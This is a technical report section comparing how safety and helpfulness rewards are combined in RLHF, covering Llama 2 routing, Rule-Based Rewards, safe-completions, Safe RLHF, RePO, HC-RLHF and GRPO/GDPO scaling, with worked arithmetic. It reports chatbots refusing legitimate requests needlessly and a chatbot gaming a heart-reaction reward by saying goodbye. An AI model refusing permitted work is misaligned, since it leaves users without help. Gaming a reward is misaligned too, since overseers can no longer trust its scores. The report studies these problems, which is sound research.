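No published experiment appears to vary a routing rule and an auxiliary safety loss together. Meta tested the loss only on the safety model and did not report how a chatbot trained without it behaved. The claim that routing depends on the auxiliary loss is therefore based on the mathematics of the ranking loss and on the safety model's better recall.

The closest experiment is by Pandit and colleagues, who combined two cost models, their own and the one from *Safe RLHF*, with two training objectives. One objective was the adjustable penalty from *Safe RLHF*, and the other was their own fixed penalty, based on a function that is zero until the cost passes a limit. They reported two percentages for each combination, and higher is better for both.

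On the first measure, the original cost model and objective scored 64.0%. Changing only the objective raised this to 70.3%, and changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%. Changing both raised it to 93.6%, more than the 81.6% expected from adding the two gains. The second measure shows the same pattern, with 90.3% for both changes against an expected 69.4% (own arithmetic).

The two parts evidently reinforced each other, as one would expect if a penalty with a fixed limit works well only when the cost model puts its boundary in the right place. But Pandit and colleagues' cost model differs from the original in its training data and starting model as well as its loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. Neither objective is a routing rule, and the evaluation used a random selection from their own prompts. The result still supports the general idea that a threshold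 and the scores behind it should be designed together.

To test the calibration argument directly, a developer could train two safety models on the same data, one with the auxiliary loss and one without. The developer would then use each safety model to train two chatbots, one with tags alone and one with tags and a threshold. Each safety model would need its own threshold, chosen so that both flag the same share of safe answers. Otherwise the ranking-only model might do badly just because 0.15 was the wrong threshold for it. If the argument is right, the auxiliary loss should matter much more for the chatbots trained with a threshold than for those trained with tags alone.

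## Sums, products and constraints in place of routing

Llama 2's rule uses one of each answer's two scores and discards the other. A developer can instead use both scores by adding them, multiplying them, or maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. These methods differ in what they require of the safety model.

These methods can be compared using two made-up answers to a harmful request, one that gives the dangerous information clearly and one that only refuses. The raw scores are the logits of the scores between 0 and 1. The example and arithmetic are this report's own.

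| | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw helpfulness | Raw safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | −1.39 | 2.94 |

Under Llama 2's rule, the unsafe answer gets 0.10 whether or not the prompt has a safety tag, because its safety score is below 0.15. The refusal gets 0.95 on a tagged prompt and 0.20 on an untagged one, so it scores higher in both cases, though by only 0.10 when the prompt is untagged.

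### Adding a safety term

The simplest sum is a weighted average of the two scores. With weights of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on helpfulness, the unsafe answer scores 0.66 and the refusal about 0.43. The refusal wins only if the weight on safety is above 0.45 (own arithmetic). The developer therefore has to find the right weight, which depends on how helpful an unsafe answer can be.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards find the weights by fitting them to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used no separate safety reward model. They broke OpenAI's safety instructions down into simple statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model acting as a grader answers yes or no to each, and its probability of "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i(p,c)$ for prompt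 $p$ and answer $c$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and $w_i$ are the weights. There are about 20 terms in the sum. Some of them combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each training prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The safety instructions determine the right order, and the fitting minimises a hinge loss over pairs in which $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$:

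$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\text{average of }\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is zero when the better answer's combined score is at least 1 higher than the other's. Because the combined score includes the helpfulness score, the fitted safety terms are as large as needed to outweigh a bad answer's higher helpfulness score.

Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand. They gave an ideal answer 1 point and an answer with disallowed content −1, then tested the same weights multiplied by 10. The size of the weights determines which answer wins in our example. With the smaller weights, the unsafe answer would get 2.20 − 1 = 1.20 and the refusal −1.39 + 1 = −0.39, so the unsafe answer would win. With the larger weights, they would get −7.80 and 8.61, so the refusal would win. The multiplier has to exceed 1.79 for the refusal to win, and 2.29 for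 it to lead by the 1 point that the hinge loss requires. We calculated these scores and thresholds ourselves, assuming that the grader assigns its labels with full certainty and classifies the refusal as ideal.

The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for a low error rate. People labelled only 518 answers, which Mu and colleagues used to improve the grader's instructions.

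They compared the resulting chatbot with one trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety data. Experienced annotators produced that data by rating four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first three columns below come from a blind human evaluation on 353 prompts, and F1 combines the two columns before it. The last column comes from an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

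| Training | No disallowed content | Legitimate requests not refused | F1 | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The chatbot trained with Rule-Based Rewards had the best F1, but it was only 1.3 points ahead of the helpfulness-only chatbot, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The two differ much more clearly on the WildChat test. In exchange for fewer refusals, the chatbot trained on the sum produced disallowed content on 4.0% of the unsafe prompts in that test, about 20 times as often as the chatbot trained on human safety data (own arithmetic). The test used the same propositions as the training, but the three chatbots ranked in the same order under Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

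The human data was a second version. A chatbot trained on the first version refused every legitimate request in the evaluation, because annotators had supplied three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, the imbalance made needless refusals score almost as high as useful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding refusals of legitimate requests as examples of bad answers. Rule-Based Rewards avoid the problem because the grader directly penalises each needless refusal the policy produces.

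In smaller chatbots, fitted weights gave a better balance than hand-set ones. The headings of the last two columns in the source table appear to be swapped, so this comparison follows the accompanying text and charts.

| Reward | Refusals in the ideal style | No disallowed content | Legitimate requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
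| Hand-set weights × 10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data plus fitted rules | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |

The small hand-set weights did better on safety than our two answers would suggest. OpenAI's helpfulness model didn't consistently score forbidden content above refusals, so the safety term probably had a smaller gap to close. The last two rows show that the method can also correct an overcautious reward model. With the rules added to the reward model trained on human safety data, the share of legitimate requests answered rose 16 points and safety fell 3 points.

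One variant tested by Mu and colleagues comes close to comparing a sum with routing. It dropped the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts, leaving only the rules, but kept it on other prompts. This is routing by tag, as in Llama 2, but with rules in place of the safety model. Needless refusals rose slightly. The increase may be small because the rules penalise refusing a legitimate request, which Llama 2's safety model was not specifically trained to do.

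A sum of this kind still depends on sorting the prompts. The rules that apply to a prompt depend on its response type, which can be a firm refusal, a gentler refusal for subjects such as self-harm, or compliance. An automatic classifier assigned the types. People disagreed with it on 15% of the prompts it marked for compliance and 10% of those it marked for a firm refusal. If the type is wrong, the rules reward the wrong behaviour, much as happens with a wrong safety tag, but the helpfulness score still counts toward the total.

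The method of Mu and colleagues also depends on a capable grader. The largest grader they tried judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused more often, because those graders' scores mainly favored refusal.

Meta has used fixed weights with three reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a third model that predicts whether a user will react to an answer with a heart emoji, testing it at weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16% respectively, and safety also got somewhat worse.

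Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot with the highest weight learned to say goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes in every turn. The heart model also tended to score justified refusals low, because people rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the heart model's training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

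Han and colleagues used a variant of Mixture of Judges, a Meta framework from 2024 also known as CGPO, which gives each goal its own reward function and optimises the policy under constraints. In this variant, each reward model also had its own set of prompts, with safety scores applied to adversarial prompts and helpfulness scores to general instructions. The arrangement resembles DeepSeek-R1's routing by dataset, with weights that set how much each dataset counts rather than adding up the scores of a single answer. If it works the same way, the safety reward can't correct the heart model on the prompts that the heart model scores. Han and colleagues suggest that a better remedy for the goodbyes would be a constraint that rewards a likely heart only when the helpfulness score is high.

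### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI later moved from a sum to a product. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the training method behind GPT-5's safety behaviour, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

with a helpfulness score $h_i$ and a safety score $s_i$, both from 0 to 1. The unsafe answer in our example gets 0.09 and the refusal 0.19. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets nothing however helpful it is, which no weighted average can ensure. The safety score also reflects severity: it is 0 for a severe or definite violation, 1 for full compliance, and in between for borderline cases. A policy can therefore improve its reward by making a bad answer less harmful, before it has learned to make it safe.

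If the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores and the helpfulness model gave every refusal 0, a refusal and a severely unsafe answer would both get a reward of 0, and the policy would have no reason to prefer refusing (own derivation). OpenAI avoids this by counting two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example through a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. The helpfulness model returns one score, which is high if the answer does well on either.

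A bare refusal still earns little reward. If adding an explanation and a useful alternative raised the refusal's helpfulness from 0.20 to 0.60, its reward would rise from 0.19 to 0.57 (own example). When a full answer would get a low safety score, the policy does best by giving the most helpful safe response.

The difference from refusal training is clearest on requests with both innocent and harmful uses. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The older model o3, trained to decide whether to comply or refuse, answered an innocently worded version in full but refused one that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even for the innocent version, but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to draft a list of questions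 for a supplier.

The prompt still matters somewhat. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the model should refuse a user who states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

OpenAI tested the approach with two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

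In the controlled pair, the new training made answers safer on prompts with unclear intent and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe answers, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. The production pair differed more, with GPT-5 Thinking 9 percentage points safer than o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

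Human reviewers broadly agreed when they judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The win rate is how often they found a model's answer strictly more helpful than its counterpart's.

| | Rated safe | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
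| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe answers were also milder. In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The controlled comparison is good evidence for the training method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the supervised stage before reinforcement learning also changed. In that stage, the model learned from examples of direct answers, partial answers that left out dangerous detail, and refusals with alternatives, rather than just complying or refusing. Adding the scores, with enough weight on safety, might have produced similar results, but OpenAI reports no such test.

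### Limiting the average cost

A constraint lets the developer state how much harm is acceptable and leaves the weight to the training algorithm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, where a positive cost means harmful. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limited the average instead:

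$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

$R$ is the helpfulness reward, $C$ is the cost and $-d$ is the limit on the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward with a changing penalty. Apart from a scaling factor, each answer counts as $R-\lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ follows the update

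$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

$J_C$ is a moving average of the cost plus $d$, so it is positive when the policy is over the limit, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. An average cost 5 above the limit would raise $\lambda$ to 1.05 in one update, and an average 5 below would lower it to 0.95. The percentage change shrinks as $\lambda$ does. From 0.1, the same excess would raise $\lambda$ by only 0.5% (own arithmetic), so a penalty that has almost disappeared returns slowly if the policy becomes unsafe again.

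The cost in our example is the raw safety score with its sign reversed, which is 2.20 for the unsafe answer and −2.94 for the refusal. With $\lambda=0.5$, the unsafe answer gets 1.10 and the refusal 0.09. With $\lambda=1$, the unsafe answer gets 0 and the refusal 1.56. The refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.70 (own arithmetic). Which answer training favours therefore depends on $\lambda$, and so on how safe the policy's other answers have recently been.

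Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, for three rounds. Each round began with new answers from the current chatbot and new human labels. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The chatbot also became more useful. Human judges rated the final version 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, while GPT-4's ratings gave gains of 245 and 268. If the Elo scale takes its usual form, the human ratings mean that people would prefer the final version about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness (own arithmetic). Alpaca-7B had little or no safety training, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

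To test whether the adaptive multiplier helps, Dai and colleagues also trained with a fixed penalty, $R-\nu C$, at seven values of $\nu$. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness over safety, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adaptive version. An adaptive penalty helps because it can be strong while the policy is unsafe and weaken later, so that training doesn't keep making the policy more cautious. However, GPT-4 judged this comparison, the results appear only in a chart, and a weight between 2 and 5 might have done better than any of the seven.

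### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A model can meet a limit on average safety cost and still give some unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a chatbot gives an extremely cautious answer to one prompt, with a cost of −10, and a harmful answer to another, with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the chatbot satisfies a limit of 0 although half of its answers are unsafe.

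With the two answers in our example, a policy could give the unsafe one 57% of the time and still have an average cost of zero or less. A stricter limit leaves less room for this but doesn't rule it out. Peng and colleagues' pair would fail the limit of −3 from Dai and colleagues' later rounds, but a pair with costs of −12 and 5 would pass (own arithmetic).

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) removes the credit for being safer than necessary. It replaces the cost with $\{C\}^+=\max(C,0)$, so that a safe answer counts as 0 rather than as a negative number:

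$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,\{C(x,y)\}^+\big]$$

The penalty for drifting from the starting policy applies here too. In Peng and colleagues' example, the average is now 2.5, and only removing the unsafe answer can bring it to 0. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows by an amount proportional to this average and never falls, so it keeps rising until it reaches a fixed maximum or the policy stops giving unsafe answers.

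In practice, the algorithm splits each batch of answers at a cost threshold of zero. It trains on helpfulness alone for answers on the safe side, and on a mixture of helpfulness and cost for the rest. This brings back a threshold much like Llama 2's, since how safe an answer is stops mattering once the answer is on the safe side. Unlike in Llama 2, an unsafe answer still earns some reward for helpfulness until the multiplier is large.

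Under RePO, our refusal therefore gets no reward for being safe, only its raw helpfulness of −1.39. The unsafe answer gets 0 when $\lambda=1$ and −2.20 when $\lambda=2$. The refusal scores higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.63, compared with 0.70 under Safe RLHF (own arithmetic). However, RePO gives the policy less reason to be more cautious than the cost model requires.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The first two columns of results come from a Safe RLHF cost model, and the last comes from GPT-4's judgments on a different set of prompts.

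| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
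| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show compensation. The Llama chatbot's average cost was nearly 7 below zero, yet almost a quarter of its answers had a cost above zero. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth. It also slightly raised the average helpfulness score of both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it for both.

The first two columns overstate how well every method trained on that cost model performs, because a policy learns to score well on the model used to train it. GPT-4's ratings are much less favorable, though some of the gap may come from the different prompts. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used chatbots that the developers of Safe RLHF and SACPO had already released, so differences in training may account for some of RePO's lead.

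### A guarantee about the average

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that it estimates the average cost from a limited sample, so a chatbot may meet the cost limit in training and exceed it on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a margin for error and a final test.

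During training, the constraint applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so the policy has to stay further below the limit when its costs vary a lot. Afterwards, the finished chatbot answers $m$ prompts set aside for the test. The algorithm subtracts the limit from each cost and calculates an upper bound on the true average from the sample mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

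$$U=\bar g+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

Here $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of approving a chatbot whose true average is over the limit. If $U$ is zero or less, the algorithm returns the chatbot. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. The guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test.

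This protects against an unlucky sample, but it still lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. Suppose a chatbot gives our unsafe answer to half of 1,000 test prompts and the refusal to the other half. The average cost is −0.37, and with $\delta=0.1$ the upper bound is −0.27 (own arithmetic), which is below the limit of 0, so the chatbot passes.

In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never approved a chatbot that was over the limit. This fits the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because zero failures in 30 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10% (own arithmetic, at 95% confidence). In single trials with a larger model, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's on 100 test prompts, by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness.

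The larger difficulty is that a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, without the classification terms that Safe RLHF adds to the loss. The limit on the average cost therefore has no fixed relation to that boundary. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged, but it could make a chatbot fail a safety test it had passed (own derivation). Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for both methods, so their version of Safe RLHF also lacked the labels that set its threshold.

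### Which rules need a fixed zero point

The following test shows which rules depend on the zero point. Suppose the safety model scores every answer to one prompt 1 point too high in raw safety. This error doesn't change a ranking loss. The table shows the rewards before and after the error, with the unsafe answer first and the refusal second (own arithmetic).

| Rule | Correct safety scores | 1 point too high | Does the winner change? |
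|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.23 and 0.98 | No |
| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.90 and 0.20 | Yes |
| Rule-Based Rewards, hand-set weights × 10 | −7.80 and 8.61 | −6.80 and 9.61 | No |
| Sum of raw scores, or Safe RLHF with $\lambda=1$ | 0.00 and 1.56 | 1.00 and 2.56 | No |
| Product | 0.09 and 0.19 | 0.21 and 0.20 | Yes |
| RePO with $\lambda=2$ | −2.20 and −1.39 | −0.20 and −1.39 | Yes |

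Adding the same amount to both answers' raw scores doesn't change which answer has the higher sum. Training that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, or with a prediction based on the prompt, cancels the added amount. It no longer cancels exactly if the developer first converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. A sum does need a reliable scale, because doubling all the raw safety scores has the same effect as doubling the weight on safety. With an initial weight of 0.5, that would change the winner from the unsafe answer to the refusal.

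Products, RePO and Llama 2's threshold need the zero point to be right on every prompt. In a product, clearly unsafe answers must score close to 0. In the example above, the unsafe answer overtakes the refusal once its safety score passes 0.21. But multiplying all the safety scores by the same positive number would scale every reward equally and leave the order unchanged.

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF fall between these. At any moment the multiplier is a fixed weight, so the error doesn't change the order of two answers to one prompt. But the multiplier responds to the average cost over the whole mix of prompts, which has to be correct. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. If the cost model underestimated the cost of chemistry answers and overestimated the cost of cooking answers by the same amount, and the two were equally common, the average would be right. With the same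 errors, RePO would penalise good recipes and let dangerous chemistry through.

The case for an auxiliary safety loss is therefore strongest for thresholds, products and RePO. A developer whose safety model was trained only on rankings would do better to use tags alone or a sum, and would then need to ensure that the safety scores are on a suitable scale relative to the helpfulness scores.

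## How reward scaling changes what the routed scores teach

A policy learns from scores only through advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer scored than a baseline. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. A routed score of 0.48 can therefore make an answer more or less likely, depending on the baseline and on how the algorithm scales the scores.

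### One scale for two reward models

In Llama 2's training, Meta put each routed score through the logit function and then whitened the results across the batch. The logit function stretches both ends of the scale, so differences between answers that a reward model scores near 0 or 1 count for more. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to its logit, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50, six times as much (own arithmetic). The stretching probably affects safety scores most, since the auxiliary safety loss pushes them towards 0 and 1.

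Because Meta routed before whitening, one batch average and one standard deviation served both reward models. That causes trouble if their scores are distributed differently. Suppose half of a batch comes from tagged prompts and receives safety scores, and the other half receives helpfulness scores (own example and arithmetic):

| | Safety scores | Helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 2 | 0 |
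| Standard deviation | 3 | 1 |
| Whitened reward of an average answer | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Gain from one standard deviation of improvement | 1.22 | 0.41 |

An average answer to a tagged prompt now scores higher than an average answer to an untagged one, although each is typical for its reward model. Improvements in safety also count three times as much as improvements in helpfulness. The drift penalty adds to the imbalance, because a penalty of 0.2 cancels about half of the gain on an untagged prompt but only a sixth of the gain on a tagged one. How much the two spreads differed in Llama 2's own batches is unknown.

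PPO's value model corrects the first of these distortions. It predicts the reward from the prompt and whatever the policy has written so far. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a study of chatbots for dementia care, give the usual formulas:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants close to 1 that reduce the influence of later steps. If both constants equal 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction (own derivation).

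Once the value model has learned that tagged prompts average 0.41 and untagged ones −0.41, an average answer to either kind gets an advantage of zero. But PPO subtracts the value model's prediction without dividing by the spread, so the gains of 1.22 and 0.41 remain. Rescaling the advantages across the whole batch wouldn't change their ratio, because it would divide both by the same number.

### Scaling within a group

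GRPO takes its baseline from the $G$ answers it samples for one prompt. If their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $j$ is

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each prompt now has its own average and standard deviation, so an answer one standard deviation above its group's average gets an advantage of 1, whether the safety model or the helpfulness model scored it. Both distortions disappear if one reward model scores the whole group, as in DeepSeek-R1.

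However, group scaling also magnifies differences that hardly matter. Four refusals with safety scores of 0.93, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95 are practically equal, but after the logit step, group scaling gives the best an advantage of 1.47 and the worst −1.36 (this report's own example and arithmetic). The policy would learn from what may be noise in the safety model about as strongly as from a real difference between a safe and an unsafe answer.

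Some developers subtract the group average from each score but don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, name Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples, and explain that the aim was to stop a question's difficulty from biasing its weight in training. With two reward models, skipping the division would bring back the unequal spreads in their scores (own inference).

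### The comedy roast under group scaling

A group on an untagged prompt can contain scores from both reward models. The table shows the effect for four of the published answers to the comedy roast prompt, scored under Llama 2's routing rule without a safety tag and then scaled as a group. The last column repeats the calculation without the harsh roast, the only answer below the safety threshold (own calculation).

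| Answer | Routed score | Logit | Advantage | Advantage without the harsh roast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder roast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| Refusal followed by gentle jokes | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.44 | −0.35 |
| Refusal with general advice | 0.41 | −0.36 | 0.23 | −1.01 |
| Harsh roast | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.66 | |

Adding one unsafe answer turns the advantage of both refusals from negative to positive, so training now encourages refusing instead of discouraging it, even though the refusals are the same. Meta used PPO for Llama 2-Chat, so this example, which uses a later algorithm, illustrates the rule but doesn't reconstruct Meta's training.

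The sign changes because the harsh roast lowers the group average from 0.07 to −0.68, so dropping the division by the standard deviation wouldn't prevent it. The division instead narrows the milder roast's lead over the plain refusal, from 2.37 to 0.76. In a larger group where the other three answers are equally common, the refusal with jokes gets a positive advantage once about 5% of the answers are harsh roasts, and the plain refusal does once about 14% are. In a group of 16, that takes one harsh roast for the refusal with jokes and three for the plain refusal (own arithmetic).

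The push towards refusing should fade as the policy stops writing harsh roasts, because the group average then recovers. It could still do lasting damage if the policy has almost stopped writing the milder roast by then. GRPO compares only the answers it samples, so it can't reward a good answer that never appears.

A good value model in PPO would produce much the same signs. If the policy wrote these four answers equally often, the model should predict an average raw score of −0.68 before the answer begins, and both refusals would score higher. But its prediction reflects many earlier answers, so one unusual sample would barely change it.

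With group scaling, one wrong safety score also changes the training signal for every answer in the group. If the harsh roast had narrowly passed the 0.15 threshold, it would have received its helpfulness score of 0.65. Its advantage would then be 0.92 instead of −1.66, and the two refusals would have advantages of −0.65 and −1.29 (own arithmetic).

### Scaling each reward separately

A developer who uses both scores has to decide whether to combine them before or after scaling. Developers commonly add the rewards first and then apply GRPO to the total. Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, showed in January 2026 that adding first discards information.

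Suppose an answer earns one point for being safe and one for being helpful, and GRPO compares two answers. If they earn 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they earn 0 and 2, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, because the division by the standard deviation removes the larger gap. An answer that is both safe and helpful then gets no more encouragement than one that is only safe. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. The roast calculations divide by $n$, which would give −1 and 1.)

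GDPO, which stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, scales each of the $n$ rewards within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_{\text{sum}}=A_1+A_2+\dots+A_n,\qquad A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The pair earning 0 and 1 still gets −0.71 and 0.71, but the pair earning 0 and 2 gets −1.41 and 1.41. A last step then scales these totals across the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

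GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two scaled rewards cancel and the advantages are still zero. The same happens whenever the two rewards add up to the same total for every answer in the group (own derivation). The policy therefore learns nothing under either method from a group in which every answer is either helpful or safe but not both, unless one reward has a higher weight.

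Whether the scores are scaled before or after they are added makes a large difference to the roast. The next table shows both versions, starting from each answer's raw helpfulness and safety scores and weighting the two equally. It leaves out GDPO's last step, which would not change any sign here (own calculation).

| Answer | Sum, then scale (GRPO) | Scale, then sum (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Milder roast | −0.60 | 0.34 |
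| Refusal followed by gentle jokes | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Refusal with general advice | 1.00 | −0.23 |
| Harsh roast | −1.33 | −0.35 |

The raw safety scores of these answers are 5.5 times as spread out as the helpfulness scores. Under GRPO, safety therefore determines the ranking almost entirely, and the plain refusal ranks first. GDPO gives both rewards the same spread, and the milder roast ranks first by a narrow margin. With a nominal weight of one half on each score, safety has much more influence under GRPO than under GDPO.

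Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In the mathematics runs, the policy received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME is a benchmark of competition mathematics, and CodeContests is a benchmark of competition programming.

| Measure and starting model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% |
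| Tool calls in the correct format, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME answers over the length limit, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| CodeContests tests passed, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.2% | 65.8% |

GDPO scored 6.3 points higher than GRPO on AIME, mostly because it preserved accuracy that GRPO lost while shortening the answers. The 1.5B model had already scored 29.8% before this training. GRPO did slightly better on a few benchmarks. In the tool-calling test, subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy, but none of the answers had the correct format.

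Some of their findings may carry over to safety. With both methods, the policies learned the easy reward first. Within about 100 steps, the 1.5B policy scored nearly perfectly on length, while its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B policy exceeded the limit. Refusing is an easy way to earn a safety reward, so a modest cut in that reward's weight might do equally little to prevent needless refusals (own inference).

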